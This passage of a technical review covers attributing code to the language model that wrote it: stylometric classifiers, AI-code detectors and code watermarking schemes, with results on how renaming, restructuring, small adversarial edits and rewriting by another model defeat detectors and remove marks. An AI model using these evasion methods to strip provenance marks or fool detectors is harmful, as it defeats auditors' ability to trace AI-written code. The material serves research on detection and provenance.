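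GPT-5 remained easy to recognise. When the classifier had to choose between GPT-5's solution and another model's, it was still right 93% to 96% of the time. Length explains part of this, because choosing the longer solution picked GPT-5's over Grok's 85% of the time. Some of GPT-5's constructs also survived. For example, in a function that checks whether all tuples in a collection have the same length, GPT-5's exception handler for an empty collection was still there after the program had replaced the names.

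Longer programs give a classifier more evidence. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 server programs from 20 models for *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. Their best classifier identified the right model 95.8% of the time with five candidates and 88.5% with all 20. They report 91% accuracy on minified code, which has no comments or unnecessary spaces, and 93% after a tool had shortened the names. Accuracy was 85% on code that one tool had obfuscated and another had partly restored.

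These figures are much higher than those of Barkhordar and Thapa, probably because each program contains more choices and the classifier was trained on about 2,000 programs per model. The test may also have been easier, because each model wrote ten programs for every task. Unless the researchers kept those ten together when dividing the data, the classifier had already been trained on the same model's solutions to the test tasks.

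Most evidence about compiled code comes from research on human programmers. Tihanyi and colleagues cite studies in which stylistic markers often survived compilation, and attribution was still more accurate than guessing when the compiler varied. A compiler usually keeps library calls and error handling, as Barkhordar and Thapa's program did, so their test roughly indicates what would remain of a model's style. It suggests that a short compiled function would seldom be enough to identify the model that wrote it, but a large program might be. An optimising compiler would, however, remove more than their program did.

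### Separating a model's habits from the task

Two models solving the same problem often write much the same code, which can hide the differences between them. The classifier in *Code Fingerprints* tries to subtract what they share. A neural network converts a piece of code into an embedding of 768 numbers, h. A second network uses h to estimate the part that depends on the task, and the classifier receives only the remainder:

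h_model = h − h_task

Training has two goals. The classifier should name the right model from h_model, and h_task should be similar for any two solutions to the same problem. Training therefore minimises

L = L_class + 0.2 × L_task

where L_class measures the classifier's errors and L_task is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the h_task values of two solutions to the same problem.

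The researchers collected nearly 92,000 solutions by four models in C, Go, Java and Python, and reserved 228 of the 2,869 problems for testing. The average F1 was 92.9% for code without comments and 98.4% for code with them. F1 was lowest for Python without comments, at 86.1%.

The subtraction added little accuracy. On Java code without comments, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time with h and 93.2% with h_model. With h_task alone it was right 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing among four models, so the method removed the model's habits from h_task. The study did not test reformatted or renamed code, and its best results came from commented code, from which evidence is easiest to remove.

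*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* reports a lower figure for model attribution. Its classifier identified the correct model out of seven 48% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common model. Most of its errors were between models from the same family.

A classifier in the same study distinguished human from model code with 93% accuracy on 528 samples, where always answering "model" would have scored 78%. But the human samples were Stack Overflow answers averaging 552 characters, while the models had to write complete solutions, which averaged 1,801 characters. The classifier may have learned to distinguish fragments from complete programs, so it may be less accurate in an audit, where human-written code usually consists of complete files.

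### Mixed and disguised code

In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained detectors with more classes than "human" and "model" to deal with files that a person and a model both wrote. Their collection has more than a million samples in seven languages, including code from 43 models. It covers general software, competition problems and research code.

In the mixed class, a person wrote code first and a model changed or extended it. The model continued a file after its first 10% to 85% of lines, filled a gap in the middle, or rewrote the whole piece. Another class contains model-written code that imitates human code. About half of it came from models prompted to write like a person. The rest came from models that the researchers had trained on 157,000 pairs of human and model code to prefer the human answers.

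The larger of their two DroidDetect detectors had an F1 of 99.3% with two classes, 95.2% when it also had to recognise mixed code, and 94.3% with all four. The next table compares an earlier version of it with other detectors on human code and on the imitations:

| Detector | Human code recognised as human | Imitations detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 53% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 84% | 48% |
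| M4 | 40% | 73% |
| M4, retrained on the collection | 91% | 67% |
| DroidDetect, larger version | 98% | 92% |

Before retraining, M4 detected 73% of the imitations but also flagged 60% of human code, which is why the first column matters. DroidDetect did well on both measures, but its training had included imitations of the same kinds, so a new form of disguise could be harder to detect.

The mixed class also gives a file the same label whether a person wrote 10% or 85% of it, and does not show which lines came from the model. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, most of the individual lines that DroidDetect flagged as machine-written were written by humans. All the mixed samples start as human code, but in a supply chain, people often edit code that a model wrote first.

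Yin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, studied edits of that second kind. An existing detector, CodeGPTSensor, correctly classified two Java functions as machine-written with 99.99% confidence. Replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop in one and renaming the variable `j` to `n` in the other made it classify both as human-written, with at least 99.9% confidence.

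They then built a tool that searches for such edits. It hides each name in turn to find those that most affect the detector's answer, and a language model suggests natural replacements. The tool also swaps equivalent loops and operators. It combines the edits over many rounds and keeps the versions that mislead the detector most while changing the code least. Yin and colleagues retrained CodeGPTSensor on a mixture of 70% original and 30% edited samples, with these effects on accuracy:

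| Test code | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Java, original | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Java, edited | 32.5% | 94.4% |
| Python, original | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Python, edited | 26.0% | 96.9% |

The tool edited human code as well as model code, and accuracy alone does not show how often the detector wrongly flagged human code as machine-written. The published precision and recall imply that, before retraining, the detector flagged nearly every edited human function in Python. After retraining, it still flagged about 13% of edited human functions in Java, compared with about 3% of unedited ones.

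The same tool made the edits for both training and testing, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of edit. For example, the tool never inserted dead code, so the detector was retrained without examples of changes like V2's counter.

### Unfamiliar projects, languages and models

A detector that scores well on familiar code can do poorly on another type of project. When Orel and colleagues trained the smaller DroidDetect model only on general software, its F1 was 99.3% on that kind of code but 53.7% on competition problems. When trained only on competition problems, it scored 98.3% on them and 49.6% on general software. Guessing would give about 50% if the two classes were the same size.

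Detectors transfer better between similar programming languages. One trained only on Java scored 96.4% on C#, which resembles Java, but 75.6% on Python. Model attribution also becomes less accurate on unfamiliar languages. The classifier in *Code Fingerprints*, trained on C, Go and Java, identified the model behind uncommented Python code 69.7% of the time. It was right 93.5% of the time when the code had comments, probably because a model's way of writing English changes little from one programming language to another.

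SemEval-2026, a public competition, included such changes in its test. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the 500,000 training samples were solutions to algorithmic problems in C++, Python and Java, about 457,000 of them in Python. The test added five other languages and research and production code. In other parts of the competition, entrants had to identify the model's family or deal with mixed and disguised code. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, describe their adapted language models as competitive in all three parts but significantly behind the best entries.

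A classifier that chooses among five models will attribute code to one of them even if a sixth model, or a person, wrote it. An auditor would need a classifier that can output "none of these" and has been tested on models absent from its training data.

### Changing models and changing programmers

Tihanyi and colleagues warn that models may converge on one style, because many are trained on overlapping collections of code and increasingly on one another's output. This would make it harder to tell which model wrote a piece of code, but not necessarily harder to detect that AI wrote it, unless the shared style also became more like that of human programmers.

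So far, models still differ greatly, even when they come from the same company. Tihanyi and colleagues measured how similarly data moves through programs written by different models, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's programs had a median similarity of 0.46 to one another and 0.31 to Gemini's, but only 0.11 to GPT-5's. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed just as clearly in their use of docstrings. A profile of one company's models may therefore fail on that company's next release, which is a more immediate problem than convergence.

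*Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) similarly concludes from the structure of code that a universal detector is not feasible. Model-written code differed measurably from human code, but the differences depended on the model and on whether the sample was a single function or a whole class.

The usual response is to retrain detectors as new models appear, as Orel and colleagues plan to do. This can work if detector developers can obtain enough samples, but Orel and colleagues left recent reasoning models out of their collection because of the cost. An auditor of older code also needs a detector that still recognises code from the models in use at the time.

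Giving detectors a class for mixed human and machine code, or retraining them on edited code, partly addresses the problem that people edit what models write. But neither Orel and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested code after months of ordinary maintenance, when several people may have changed it for different reasons.

Programmers may also pick up habits from the model-written code they read every day. A detector trained on older human code could then wrongly flag people whose style has changed. Oedingen and colleagues favoured human code from before code-generating models became common. This keeps the labels reliable, but a detector may partly learn to distinguish older code from newer code.

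Using recent code creates the opposite problem, because a model may have written some of the samples labelled human. To address this, Orel and colleagues removed the 7% of human-labelled samples that an earlier detector classified with the least confidence. That probably removed some mislabelled code, but it may also have removed code by people who write like models, whose work is most likely to be wrongly flagged as machine-written. To measure that risk, researchers would need recent code from programmers who can show that they worked without a model.

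## Watermarks in generated code

A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately puts into code and can later read with a secret key, so it does not depend on the model having distinctive habits. A marking program can influence the model's choice of tokens during generation, or it can rewrite finished code into an equivalent form. Marking during generation requires control over how the model picks its tokens, so usually only the model's operator can do it. Marking afterwards works on any code, including code that a person wrote.

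Many watermarks have no payload, so the detector reports only whether the mark is present. Others carry a few bits, which can identify a model or a provider.

### Green and red tokens

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced a widely copied way to bias these probabilities. At each step, a program hashes the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. The lists change from step to step, so no single word becomes more common overall.

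The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and S of the N tokens are green, the detector computes

z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 65 of 100 tokens are green. Then z = (65 − 50) / 5 = 3, a score that unmarked text would reach about once in 740 tries.

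The same share of green tokens is weaker evidence in a shorter piece of code. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) note in *Who Wrote this Code?* that human solutions in three common sets of Python exercises average only 57 tokens. If 37 of 57 tokens are green, again 65%, z is 2.25. About 1 in 80 unmarked pieces of that length would score that high.

### Sparing the tokens that code depends on

Code often allows only one sensible next token. In an exercise that Lee and colleagues describe, the model's preferred token after `return` was `sum`. The watermark had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed. A smaller δ would avoid such errors, but the model would then write `sum` whether it was red or green. Predictable tokens are therefore green only as often as they would be by chance, which lowers the share of green tokens and makes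 the watermark harder to detect.

The SWEET method adds δ only where the entropy is above a threshold, meaning that several next tokens are plausible. The detector also skips the predictable tokens. Suppose that 60 of 100 tokens are predictable and 30 of them are green by chance, while 32 of the other 40 are green. Counting all 100 tokens gives z = (62 − 50) / 5 = 2.4. Counting only the 40 gives z = (32 − 20) / 3.16 = 3.8.

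Lee and colleagues tested both methods with the model StarCoder on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises:

| Method | Solutions that work | AUROC | Detected, with under 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | – |
| Lists applied to every token | 29.6% | 0.822 | 40.2% |
| The same, with a stronger mark | 25.3% | 0.904 | 65.2% |
| SWEET | 32.6% | 0.943 | 83.5% |

SWEET did worse on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, where it detected 38.4% of marked solutions. Its detector must also recalculate the entropy, which requires the original model or a smaller substitute.

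STONE instead chooses which tokens to mark by their type. It leaves keywords and other syntax alone and marks the rest, mainly names and literal values. In `for value in readings:`, it could influence the choice of `value` but not of `for`, `in` or the colon. Its detector does not need the model.

In the test of STONE described earlier, Choi and colleagues detected only 42.8% of unaltered marked solutions at a false positive rate of 1%. They corrected three errors in STONE's published program, set δ to 2, the strongest value in STONE's published range, and tested 820 pairs of marked and unmarked solutions to 164 exercises. With the program's default δ of 0.5, the AUROC was about 0.64 instead of 0.869. They attribute the low detection rate to the shortness of the solutions, which fits the formula for z.

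Editing the code made little further difference. Detection was 39.5% after eight renames and between 39.5% and 39.6% after each of eight kinds of restructuring. Since the restructuring results are nearly identical even though some of the constructs are rare, most of the small loss may come from something the tests had in common, such as reprinting the code from its AST.

Other tests found renaming more harmful. A new name can change its own colour and that of the next token, because the next token's lists depend on the name. *MATRIX* (2026) adds that a two-token name may become a five-token one, and it found SWEET particularly vulnerable to renaming. *RoCoMark* (2026) also found that SWEET's AUROC fell as the share of renamed variables rose to half. A formatter can interfere too, because tokenizers usually turn spaces and line breaks into tokens. Rewriting by another model also weakens these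 watermarks. In *SWaRL* (2026), it reduced SWEET's AUROC by more than 11% in every test.

### Bits in names and equivalent constructs

Programmers can often write the same thing in two ways, such as `x = x + 1` and `x += 1`. A program that marks finished code can use one form for 0 and the other for 1, and it has many more options when it chooses names.

*Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) stores bits only in variable names. Its neural network uses the surrounding code to choose new names that make sense in context. For example, `directory` is a good replacement for a variable `dir` that holds a file path, but `res` would confuse readers.

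SrcMarker, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations*, uses both names and constructs. It hides four bits in each function by choosing a new variable name and a combination of constructs, such as `for` or `while` loops and nested or merged conditions. A second network reads the bits back. On Java functions from open-source projects, these were the results:

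| Change to the marked code | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| A quarter of variables renamed | 84.1% |
| Half of variables renamed | 79.9% |
| All variables renamed | 62.7% |
| Up to three constructs changed | 75.1% |

Guessing would get half the bits right, and all four bits of a function right one time in 16, so a match in a single function proves little. Yang and colleagues therefore pool the bits from all the functions in a project. Ten functions hold 40 bits, and guessing would get 28 or more of them right less than 1% of the time. After someone renames half the variables, about 32 bits should still be correct, which is enough to confirm the mark. After complete renaming, only about 25 would be correct, which is too few. With 50 marked functions, the mark could usually be confirmed even after complete renaming, because about 125 of the 200 bits should be correct and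 about 117 would be enough. Pooling can confirm a suspected origin, but it can't be used to identify an unknown origin because the owner has to know in advance which bits each function should contain.

ACW, another scheme that watermarks finished code, has no payload. It applies 45 refactoring rules, each of which changes nothing when applied a second time. The detector applies the rules again and reports a watermark if the code stays the same. Anyone who applied the same rules to handwritten code would therefore also watermark it.

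When Choi and colleagues tested ACW on short files, it detected the watermark in every unaltered file but in none after any single kind of change. Changing comparisons with `None` reduced detection to zero, although their mid-sized files contained only 0.3 such comparisons on average. Most files must have lost the watermark for another reason, perhaps because the test also changed their layout. *MATRIX* explains that some of ACW's rules concern formatting, so a formatter alone can break the watermark. Renaming variables also breaks it, because one rule sorts them by name.

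### Spreading an identifier across a file

The scheme that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026 puts a 24-bit identifier into finished Python code, which allows about 16.8 million different identifiers. An identifier has four characters of six bits each. For example, "gpt4" becomes 000110 001111 010011 111000. An error-correcting code then adds 8, 16 or 32 bits, from which the detector can work out bits that it fails to read. The complete codeword has 32, 40 or 56 bits. Marking and reading take six steps:

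1. Normalise the code. The program converts variable names to lower-case words joined by underscores, lengthening single words where necessary, so `n` might become `n_count`. It also converts eight kinds of construct to a standard form.
2. List the sites. The program goes through the AST in a fixed order and lists every place that can hold part of the mark. A variable holds two bits because its name can have four styles: `num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`. A construct holds one bit, for example in the choice between `a < b` and `b > a`, `a + b` and `b + a`, or `[]` and `list()`.
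3. Assign the sites. The secret key determines a shuffle that assigns each site to bits of the codeword. In a long file, each bit has several sites.
4. Rewrite the code. The program gives each site the form that represents its assigned bit.
5. Vote. To read the mark, the detector repeats the first three steps and checks which form each site has in the suspect code. Each site votes for 0 or 1, and the majority decides the bit.
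6. Correct errors. If a vote is tied or nobody voted, the detector treats the bit as missing and uses the error-correcting code to restore it.

A typical mid-sized file has 21 variables and 22 constructs, which give 2 × 21 + 22 = 64 votes, or two for each bit of a 32-bit codeword. If someone changes three constructs to their other form, the three wrong votes will fall on three different bits about 95% of the time, and each of those bits will then have one vote for 0 and one for 1. The detector treats these ties as missing bits. With this codeword length, it can restore three missing bits more than 99% of the time, but four only about 30% of the time. If two of the wrong votes fall on the same bit, there is no tie and the detector misreads the bit, which is harder to correct than a missing bit.

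### What the identifier survives

Formatting (Level 1) cannot affect the mark, because the detector reads every site from the AST. This follows from the design, and Choi and colleagues did not test it separately. For Level 2 and Level 3 changes, they measured how often the detector recovered the whole identifier. The smallest files in the table average 42 lines, the mid-sized ones 94 and the largest 463:

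| Change | Smallest files, weakest correction | Mid-sized files, strongest correction | Largest files, weakest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 variables renamed | 98.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 8 variables renamed | 1.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| 16 variables renamed | 0% | 16.2% | 100% |
| Loops and list comprehensions changed | 82.0% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Order in equality tests changed | 58.0% | 49.8% | 96.0% |
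| Operand order changed | 41.6% | 29.9% | 81.6% |

Renaming a variable can damage two bits, so eight renames can damage 16, far more than the weakest correction can restore. On the same mid-sized files, switching from the weakest to the strongest correction raised recovery after eight renames from 59.6% to 97.6%, but lowered it after operand changes from 70.4% to 29.9%. The strongest correction uses a longer codeword, which spreads the same number of votes over more bits, so each bit gets fewer votes. Changing operand order does the most damage because it affects the most constructs, about 8 of the 22 in a mid-sized file.

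The identifier is easier to recover from longer files because they provide more votes for each bit. If someone changes a random 10% of the sites and each bit has one vote, about 3.2 of the 32 bits will be wrong on average. With five votes per bit, at least three must be wrong to make the majority wrong. This happens less than 1% of the time, so on average only about 0.3 of the 32 bits will be wrong. In the tests with the weakest correction, changing 10% of sites left the identifier readable in 9.8% of the smallest files, 44.8% of the mid-sized ones and 94.1% of the largest.

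The same effect appeared in code written by models. GPT-4.1's solutions averaged 109 lines and Llama-4-Maverick's averaged 59. After eight renames, the detector recovered 58.8% of the identifiers in GPT-4.1's files and 24.4% of those in Llama's. V0 could not hold an identifier because its five variables and about five suitable constructs provide roughly 15 bits, less than half the length of the shortest codeword.

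None of these tests inserted or deleted code. V2's counter puts a variable and an addition on the detector's list, so many later sites move down the list, and their votes can go to the wrong bits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that inserted code can shift the list. Maintainers add variables all the time, and a developer who copies one function into another file changes the list completely. The recovery rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the watermark survives months of maintenance.

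Enforcing a house style can also damage the watermark. Python's style guide recommends lower-case variable names with underscores, so a developer who renames variables to match it sets both bits of every variable to 0. Mid-sized files have about 22 variables, and renaming 16 was enough to destroy most identifiers.

### SynMark: tying the mark to meaning

A watermark added during generation can also carry a payload if the detector can work out which part of the payload each token encodes. Existing schemes usually determine this from the preceding tokens. Renaming a variable changes those tokens, so the detector may assign the next token to the wrong part of the payload.

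*SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, October 2026) addresses this problem with a small neural network that reads all the code so far and assigns it one of four states. The network is trained partly on pairs of equivalent programs, so it learns to assign the same state to matching places in both. The secret key links each state to two bits of an eight-bit message.

Suppose the message is 01 10 00 11 and the model has just written `for` in V0. If the network selects the state linked to the second pair, the program raises the scores of tokens that represent 10. If someone later renames the function's earlier variables, the network should still select the same state, so the detector can match the next token to the second pair. SynMark limits the boost at many places where the model's top-ranked token is a keyword, an operator or whitespace, so that the watermark is less likely to break the code. During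 detection, another network gives less weight to tokens that seem unreliable.

On HumanEval solutions by CodeLlama, the detector read 88.5% of the watermark bits correctly from unaltered code and 82.3% after every identifier was renamed. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 87.0% and 83.8%. Restructuring reduced accuracy more, from 80.3% to 64.2% on average for solutions by OpenCoder after one to three rewrites of loops, conditions and similar constructs. The best competing method reached 60.7%.

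These percentages are for single bits, while those for the spread-spectrum scheme are for complete identifiers, so the two are not comparable. If the errors were independent, an accuracy of 82.3% per bit would yield all eight correct bits only about 21% of the time, and even unaltered code would yield them only about 38% of the time.

The link to meaning also explains only part of the result. When Xu and colleagues replaced a token-based scheme with their states but left out the second network, accuracy after renaming stayed at 67.5%. Adding the second network raised it to 77.6%. The states helped more with restructuring, raising accuracy from 55.1% to 60.3%.

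Xu and colleagues assume the code is watermarked and only decode the message, so they do not report how often the detector would find a watermark in unmarked code. They also tested only models of up to seven billion parameters, and they used the same kinds of edit in testing as in training.

### Costs of marking code

Every scheme described here risks breaking some code. SynMark lowered the share of HumanEval solutions that worked from 22.0% to 19.7% for CodeLlama and from 34.8% to 27.0% for DeepSeek-Coder. Competing methods did much worse, and one reduced CodeLlama's share to 2.4%. When Yang and colleagues ran SrcMarker on correct solutions in C++, Java and JavaScript, about 2% of the marked versions failed their tests. In a critical system, developers would have to retest the marked code before using it.

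Choi and colleagues checked only that their marked files could still be parsed, which would miss some serious faults. In their example, the scheme renames a function's parameter from `num_val` to `NumVal`, so any code that calls the function with `num_val=7` would fail. Some constructs that the scheme treats as equivalent can also behave differently. If `x` is a list, `x += y` changes the existing list, while `x = x + y` creates a new one, and other parts of the program may still refer to the old list. The scheme also prints the marked file from its AST, which leaves out comments, so a practical version would have to restore them.

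The key to a scheme that marks finished code must also be kept secure, because a thief could use it to put a provider's identifier on malicious code written by someone else. Even without a theft, the identifier shows only that somebody with the key processed the file, not that the model wrote it. Choi and colleagues suggest that providers register their keys with a central service, which could check a file against all of them in under a second. To make it harder to remove a mark through repeated queries, the service could allow only about three queries per file and reject near-identical resubmissions. These limits would also apply to legitimate auditors.

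Detecting a watermark added during generation usually requires the model's tokenizer as well as the key. A different tokenizer splits the code into different tokens, so the detector builds the wrong lists. Providers can change tokenizers between releases, and critical software may remain in use for decades. An auditor could read an old watermark only if the provider had kept the matching key, tokenizer and detector.

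### Which coding models mark their output

Choi and colleagues knew of no deployed watermark that could reliably attribute code to a model when they presented their scheme in July 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

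As Desyatirikov (2026) explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and chooses between them in a knockout tournament, rather than adding a constant to any scores. Suppose the model is naming a list and draws `valid`, `kept`, `result` and `good`. In the first round, a secret key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a 0 or a 1, and a 1 beats a 0. If `kept` and `result` win, a second key decides between them. The detector calculates the same zeros and ones for each token and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text. If the next token is almost certainly a colon, all the candidates will probably be colons, and the tournament has no effect.

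Code contains less of the watermark than most other text. Anthropic says the mark can appear where the choice of words is arbitrary, for example in comments, which are easy to delete. When Claude lightly edits a person's text, only the words Claude chose can contain the mark, and the same should apply when a coding agent changes a few lines of a file. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate for code.

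Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the watermark, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and states that marking also applies in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Six older models may not mark their text reliably if the user changes certain sampling settings. A positive result means that Claude probably processed the text at some point. It does not identify the user or the conversation, and Anthropic does not offer it as a way to tell Claude releases apart, which makes it less useful for tracing a security failure.

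Access to the detector is also limited. Anthropic offers it in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and some other groups, and to selected companies that EU law requires to check their own Claude output. Auditors outside these groups have to apply for access or work without the detector.

Desyatirikov tried to detect the watermark without the key by asking Claude models to choose one of four words after a given context. If a watermark is active, the same context should shift the choice in the same direction across different sentences. Ten versions of the test gave no conclusive result on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. A redesigned version showed a large shift, but the result was inconclusive under the planned criteria because the model refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often in some contexts than others. Claude Sonnet 5 showed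 a similar shift after Anthropic listed it as marked, but not before. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none at either time. The test used fruit names, not code, but the results suggest that an auditor without the key should not take a negative result as proof that a model leaves no mark.

Other companies are likely to follow, because the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026. Anthropic reports that other major developers have signed the same code of practice and will introduce their own watermarks. United Nations University, citing industry coverage, reports that Google already uses SynthID on text, images, audio and video. This does not show how much of the mark is present in Gemini's code. Each provider has its own key, so an auditor may need access to several detectors. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually leave out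 a watermark that depends on how the model picks its tokens.

A company that controls the prompt can itself watermark code from a closed model. PromptMark, by Fahad and colleagues, prompts the model to begin names and comments with letters from a secret list, then checks the result and requests another version if the watermark is too weak. It needed about two attempts on average, at roughly 1.5 cents each with Claude Sonnet 4. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected between 64% and 97% of watermarked solutions, depending on the model and the exercises. A separate secret list for each model would let the company identify which one wrote the code. Deleting the comments lowered the AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.946, but a developer who also renamed all the identifiers would remove everything the detector counts.

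## What is left after another model rewrites the code

A person can try to remove a watermark without finding it by asking another language model to rewrite the code. This is a Level 4 change, which can replace names, operators and structure in one step. Choi and colleagues prove that such a rewrite must destroy the watermark if two conditions hold.

### The impossibility theorem

Let S be a program, m the message that identifies its source, and K the secret key. A marking program turns S into embed(S, m, K), and a rewriter T turns the marked program into new code. The theorem has two premises:

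1. The mark leaves behaviour unchanged. Embedding alters only names, operators and the form of expressions, so the marked program returns the same outputs as S for all inputs.
2. The rewriter's output depends only on behaviour. If two programs behave identically, T is equally likely to turn either of them into any given new program.

Suppose that one copy of a program carries the identifier "gpt4" and another carries "dsk2". By the first premise, the two copies behave identically. By the second, T produces the same rewrites from both, with the same probabilities. Nothing in the new code can then depend on the identifier, so a detector can only guess:

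Pr[detect(T(embed(S, m, K)), K) = m] ≈ 1/|M|

Here |M| is the number of possible messages. With a 24-bit identifier, the chance is about one in 16.8 million. This is an average over all identifiers, since a detector that always outputs "gpt4" would be right whenever "gpt4" was the message. Longer files and stronger error correction do not change this average.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because a real model reads the source code, not a list of inputs and outputs. For example, one program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours and another by merging sorted halves. They behave identically, so the premise requires a rewriter to treat them alike. A real model would probably keep the original method in most cases, and it may also keep names and comments. The premise better describes a model that works from a specification and never sees the code, as long as the specification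 doesn't repeat the code's names or structure.

If the first premise holds, a trace can therefore survive only when the rewriter copies something that it could have changed.

### Five rewriting models

Choi and colleagues tested how much real models copy by putting their 24-bit identifier into 250 Python files, with the strongest error correction, and having five models each refactor the files. The identifier was still readable in 82 files (32.8%) after refactoring by GPT-3.5-turbo, four (1.6%) after Qwen3-Coder-30B, one (0.4%) each after GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and none after GPT-4.1.

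Even the smallest of these nonzero numbers is evidence of copying, because if both premises held exactly, the chance of reading even one correct identifier in 250 files would be about one in 67,000. In files where the identifier survived GPT-3.5's rewrite, the model had often renamed only some of the variables or restructured the code around the original names. Choi and colleagues attribute the 32.8% to incomplete refactoring, not to the strength of the watermark, and the results of the four better models support this explanation.

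The near-zero figures count only complete identifiers, so the better models may have left partial traces. An owner who suspects a particular identifier can test for it without recovering all of it. With this level of error correction, the codeword has 56 bits. At least 38 of them would match the expected codeword by chance less than 1% of the time, but a codeword with 18 wrong bits has far too many errors to correct. Choi and colleagues do not report how many individual bits survived.

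One suggestion is to combine the scheme with a watermark added during generation. This would help if the code is reformatted or its variables are renamed, but probably not much if a second model rewrites it. The original model's watermark is in its choice of tokens, and a thorough rewrite replaces those. If the second model adds its own watermark, that watermark identifies the second model.

### Schemes that report better survival

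More of the mark reportedly survives in four other schemes. *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) describes RoSeMary, which hides four bits in a function's names and constructs, as SrcMarker does. The network that reads the bits is also trained on altered versions of the marked code. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B refactored marked Python functions with an instruction to remove the watermark, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

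Zhang and colleagues call this strong robustness, but their results for other languages show that such evidence can be weak. After a smaller model refactored the code, they counted a function as marked if at least three of its four bits matched. This rule found 66% of marked C++ functions and 54% of marked Java functions, and wrongly flagged 30% of unmarked ones. With random bits, at least three of the four would match 31% of the time. For Java, a match is therefore less than twice as likely in marked code as in unmarked.

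RoSeMary also lets an owner prove a match in court using a zero-knowledge proof, which discloses only that a statement is true. This keeps the mark secret for later use, but it does not reduce the probability that three bits match by chance.

RoCoMark, another four-bit scheme, trains on real rewrites. It first learns to hide its bits in names and constructs and to read them back. A language model then rewrites marked code, and the detector learns to give each original and its rewrite similar embeddings. In the last stage, an attacker model writes new rewriting prompts and refines them based on which damaged the mark most, while the scheme retrains on the results. The final test used attacks from much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged over five of them, *RoCoMark* reports an AUROC of 0.742 and a bit accuracy of 75.3%.

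The scheme had most of its resistance to rewriting before it was trained on any model's rewrites. On rewrites by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, its AUROC was 0.706 after the first training stage and 0.741 at its best, and a further round of training did not improve it. On the same rewrites, RoSeMary reached 0.718 and the older SrcMarker 0.695. The wording of the rewrite prompt had a larger effect. In a test of four prompts on an early version of the scheme, all four bits stayed readable in 57% of rewrites with the mildest prompt and 31% with the harshest.

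*RoCoMark* illustrates its advantage with a function that adds up the even numbers at even positions in a list. Its marked version replaces the original `for` loop with a `while` loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash renamed the variables but kept the `while` loop, and the detector read all four bits correctly. However, in the versions marked by SrcMarker and RoSeMary, the same model turned the `for` loop into a `while` loop on its own. This weakens the example, because a `while` loop in the rewritten code is poor evidence that the marked version contained one.

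SWaRL trains the generating model to write code that a matching detector can recognise. The mark is a learned style and carries no message. *SWaRL* tested the mark against two small rewriting models. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.819 with one model and to 0.884 with the other. On HumanEval, it started at only 0.725 and fell little. SWEET lost more on HumanEval but still scored slightly higher after both rewrites.

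*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that relies on the owner keeping the unmarked originals. For each of four categories of change, such as naming or loops, a language model either makes one change to a function, which stands for 1, or makes none, which stands for 0. To read the mark, the system finds the most similar function in the owner's collection and uses a model to identify which changes separate the two. After GPT-4o had rewritten the marked code, CLASP still read 77% to 83% of the bits correctly, depending on the programming language.

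That is a good result, but a rewriting model can make the same kinds of change that the system uses to mark code. If GPT-4o turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, the system may read a 1 that nobody embedded. The main tests include no unmarked code rewritten by a model, so they don't measure how often this happens.

### Recovery, bit accuracy and AUROC

The table puts the results side by side. Strength is relative to the other rewriting models in the table.

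| Scheme | Rewriting model | Strength | Measure | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bit identifier | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Medium | Whole identifier recovered | 100% | 0.0–1.6% | almost 0% |
| 24-bit identifier | GPT-3.5-turbo | Weak | Whole identifier recovered | 100% | 32.8% | almost 0% |
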